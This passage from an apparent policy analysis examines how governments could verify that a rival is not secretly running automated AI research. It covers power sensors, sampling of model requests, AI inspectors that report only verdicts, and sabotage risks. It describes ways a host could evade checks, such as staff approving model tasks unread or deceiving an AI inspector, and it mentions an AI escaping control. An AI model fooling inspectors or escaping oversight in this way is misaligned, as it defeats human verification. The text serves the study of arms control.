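Most of these checks test whether the chips did the declared work. A recursion could pass them if the host had declared inference and was allowed to run it. The sensors would register normal current, the re-run would confirm that the declared model had produced the recorded text, and the total would add up.

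Inspectors would have to read the models' instructions and answers to learn what the models were working on. Baker and colleagues say that rules could cover such data. If 30 per cent of a site's requests concerned AI research, a random sample of 1,000 requests would usually estimate that share to within three percentage points. The same sample might show whether people or other models had set the tasks.

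Inspection could provide information that outside observation cannot about a recursion. But it would require access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, because a request to test a new training method describes the method. The host could also disguise automated research by having employees approve tasks without reading them. The two governments would first have to agree on how much human supervision was enough. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that would reduce the danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

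Employees could help inspectors learn whether people really supervise the models, since they know whether their own approval is more than a formality. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the project. A recursion would be hard to detect this way, because the more research the models took over, the fewer people would know what the models were doing.

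Scher and Thiergart also consider monitoring inference difficult, because inspectors have to know about every running copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights inside one heavily guarded data centre and watching it closely. This would make it much harder to run secret copies elsewhere, but a company with customers around the world would lose a lot by keeping its best model in one place.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

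Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the site was building a destabilising model, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". A human inspector could not easily do this without learning secrets and perhaps leaking them.

Arms controllers have used instruments in a similar way. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart without opening the missiles, by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

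Fujimoto and Benz think AI has nothing comparable to a neutron count, whose meaning experts from both countries could agree on. Those experts have no agreed measurement of the harm an AI system may do. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a large and changing body of code amounted to a recursion. If it gave no reasons for its verdict, the accused government could not show that the verdict was wrong, and the other government could not tell whether the host had deceived the inspector.

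Both governments would also have to trust the AI inspector. An inspector able to understand frontier research might have to be a frontier model itself, and neither government would readily accept one trained by the other. They could use two inspectors, one from each country, but would then need a procedure for cases where their findings differed. A mistaken finding of a violation could also give a government official grounds for sabotage.

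### What inspection shows a saboteur

Inspections can reduce the need for an attack, but they can also make one easier. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. When no level of transparency meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

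A state may fear that inspections will expose it to spying or attack. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iran may draw a similar lesson from June 2025, when Israel began bombing it the day after it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant.

For AI, the danger of disclosure depends on what is disclosed. Rivals can already find the largest data centres, so declaring their locations gives away little. But inspectors would also learn which building houses the most important work, how it gets its power and cooling, and which employees control the systems. Declaring smaller sites would reveal places a rival might never have found. An accurate report could also be dangerous if it showed that a government was obeying the rules but about to overtake its rival.

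Some proposed controls would make a site more vulnerable by design. Koopmanschap and Barten favour gathering chips into monitored facilities partly because somebody can then cut the power to all the chips from one place. That would help if inspectors found a violation, but it would also help a saboteur.

Supporters of MAIM might see this as an advantage, since they want each side's projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues even suggest joint off-switches. But a government would not accept that exposure unless it trusted its rival to attack only after a real violation. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns more generally that openness may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

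Some checks would help a saboteur more than others. Hashes do not expose the data behind them, and a chip that reports its location may reveal only the general area. Inspectors walking through a building learn far more that a saboteur could use. The less revealing methods need more development, so an agreement made in a hurry would have to rely on the more revealing ones.

### The "dead zone"

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a broader case against inspection in the same collection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into both the economy and the armed forces. The similarity means that inspectors have to look closely to find a violation, and the integration means that a close look exposes many other secrets.

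An IAEA inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's conventional forces, but inspecting an AI model might reveal its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. That information could help a rival's companies as well as its army. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the harm from such exposure will always outweigh the benefits of restraint, so an "IAEA for AI" would fail.

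Vaynman and Volpe's argument is persuasive for inspections that require a rival's experts to read the code. It is weaker for methods that let a trusted machine check the code and report the result, which could allow close inspection without exposing the code to the rival. Nobody has shown that such methods would work against a determined state, so they do not yet refute the argument. Vaynman and Volpe also expect rough parity between the leading powers and no decisive lead for whoever gets there first. A government that feared a recursion, however, would value restraint more and might accept more exposure to get it.

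They recommend an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example with separate hardware or digital watermarks. They note that such differences can result from policy. The United States and the Soviet Union put their long-range missiles in underground silos but launched their space rockets from above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart even though they had begun as similar machines.

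Marking military systems would not reveal a recursion, because a company could automate its research on ordinary commercial chips. A closer equivalent would be a rule that allows large-scale automated research only in declared buildings that serve no customers. Heavy use of such a building would then give outside observers evidence of that research. Inspectors could largely leave commercial sites alone, though they would still need to check that nobody was doing the research there. But companies could no longer move chips freely between research and serving customers, and saboteurs would know exactly which buildings to attack.

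### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

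Evaluators based at a laboratory might learn how much research its models lead and how closely people supervise them, which no satellite or power meter can show. But the pledges, as reported, give foreign governments no access. Beijing would learn only what the evaluators or the companies published, and it would have to trust people whom American companies had let in. The external auditors in the White House accord are also a domestic arrangement. Washington would learn nothing about Chinese projects from either measure.

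After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

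The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI that month, but it did not cover the training of models.

The governments would need to agree on what counts as a recursion before inspectors could look for one, and the dialogue could eventually help them do that. The incident channel may give each side some information sooner, but only what the other chooses to report. A quick warning that an AI had escaped control could help contain the accident, but it would not help a government determine whether a rival's data centre was running an unreported recursion.
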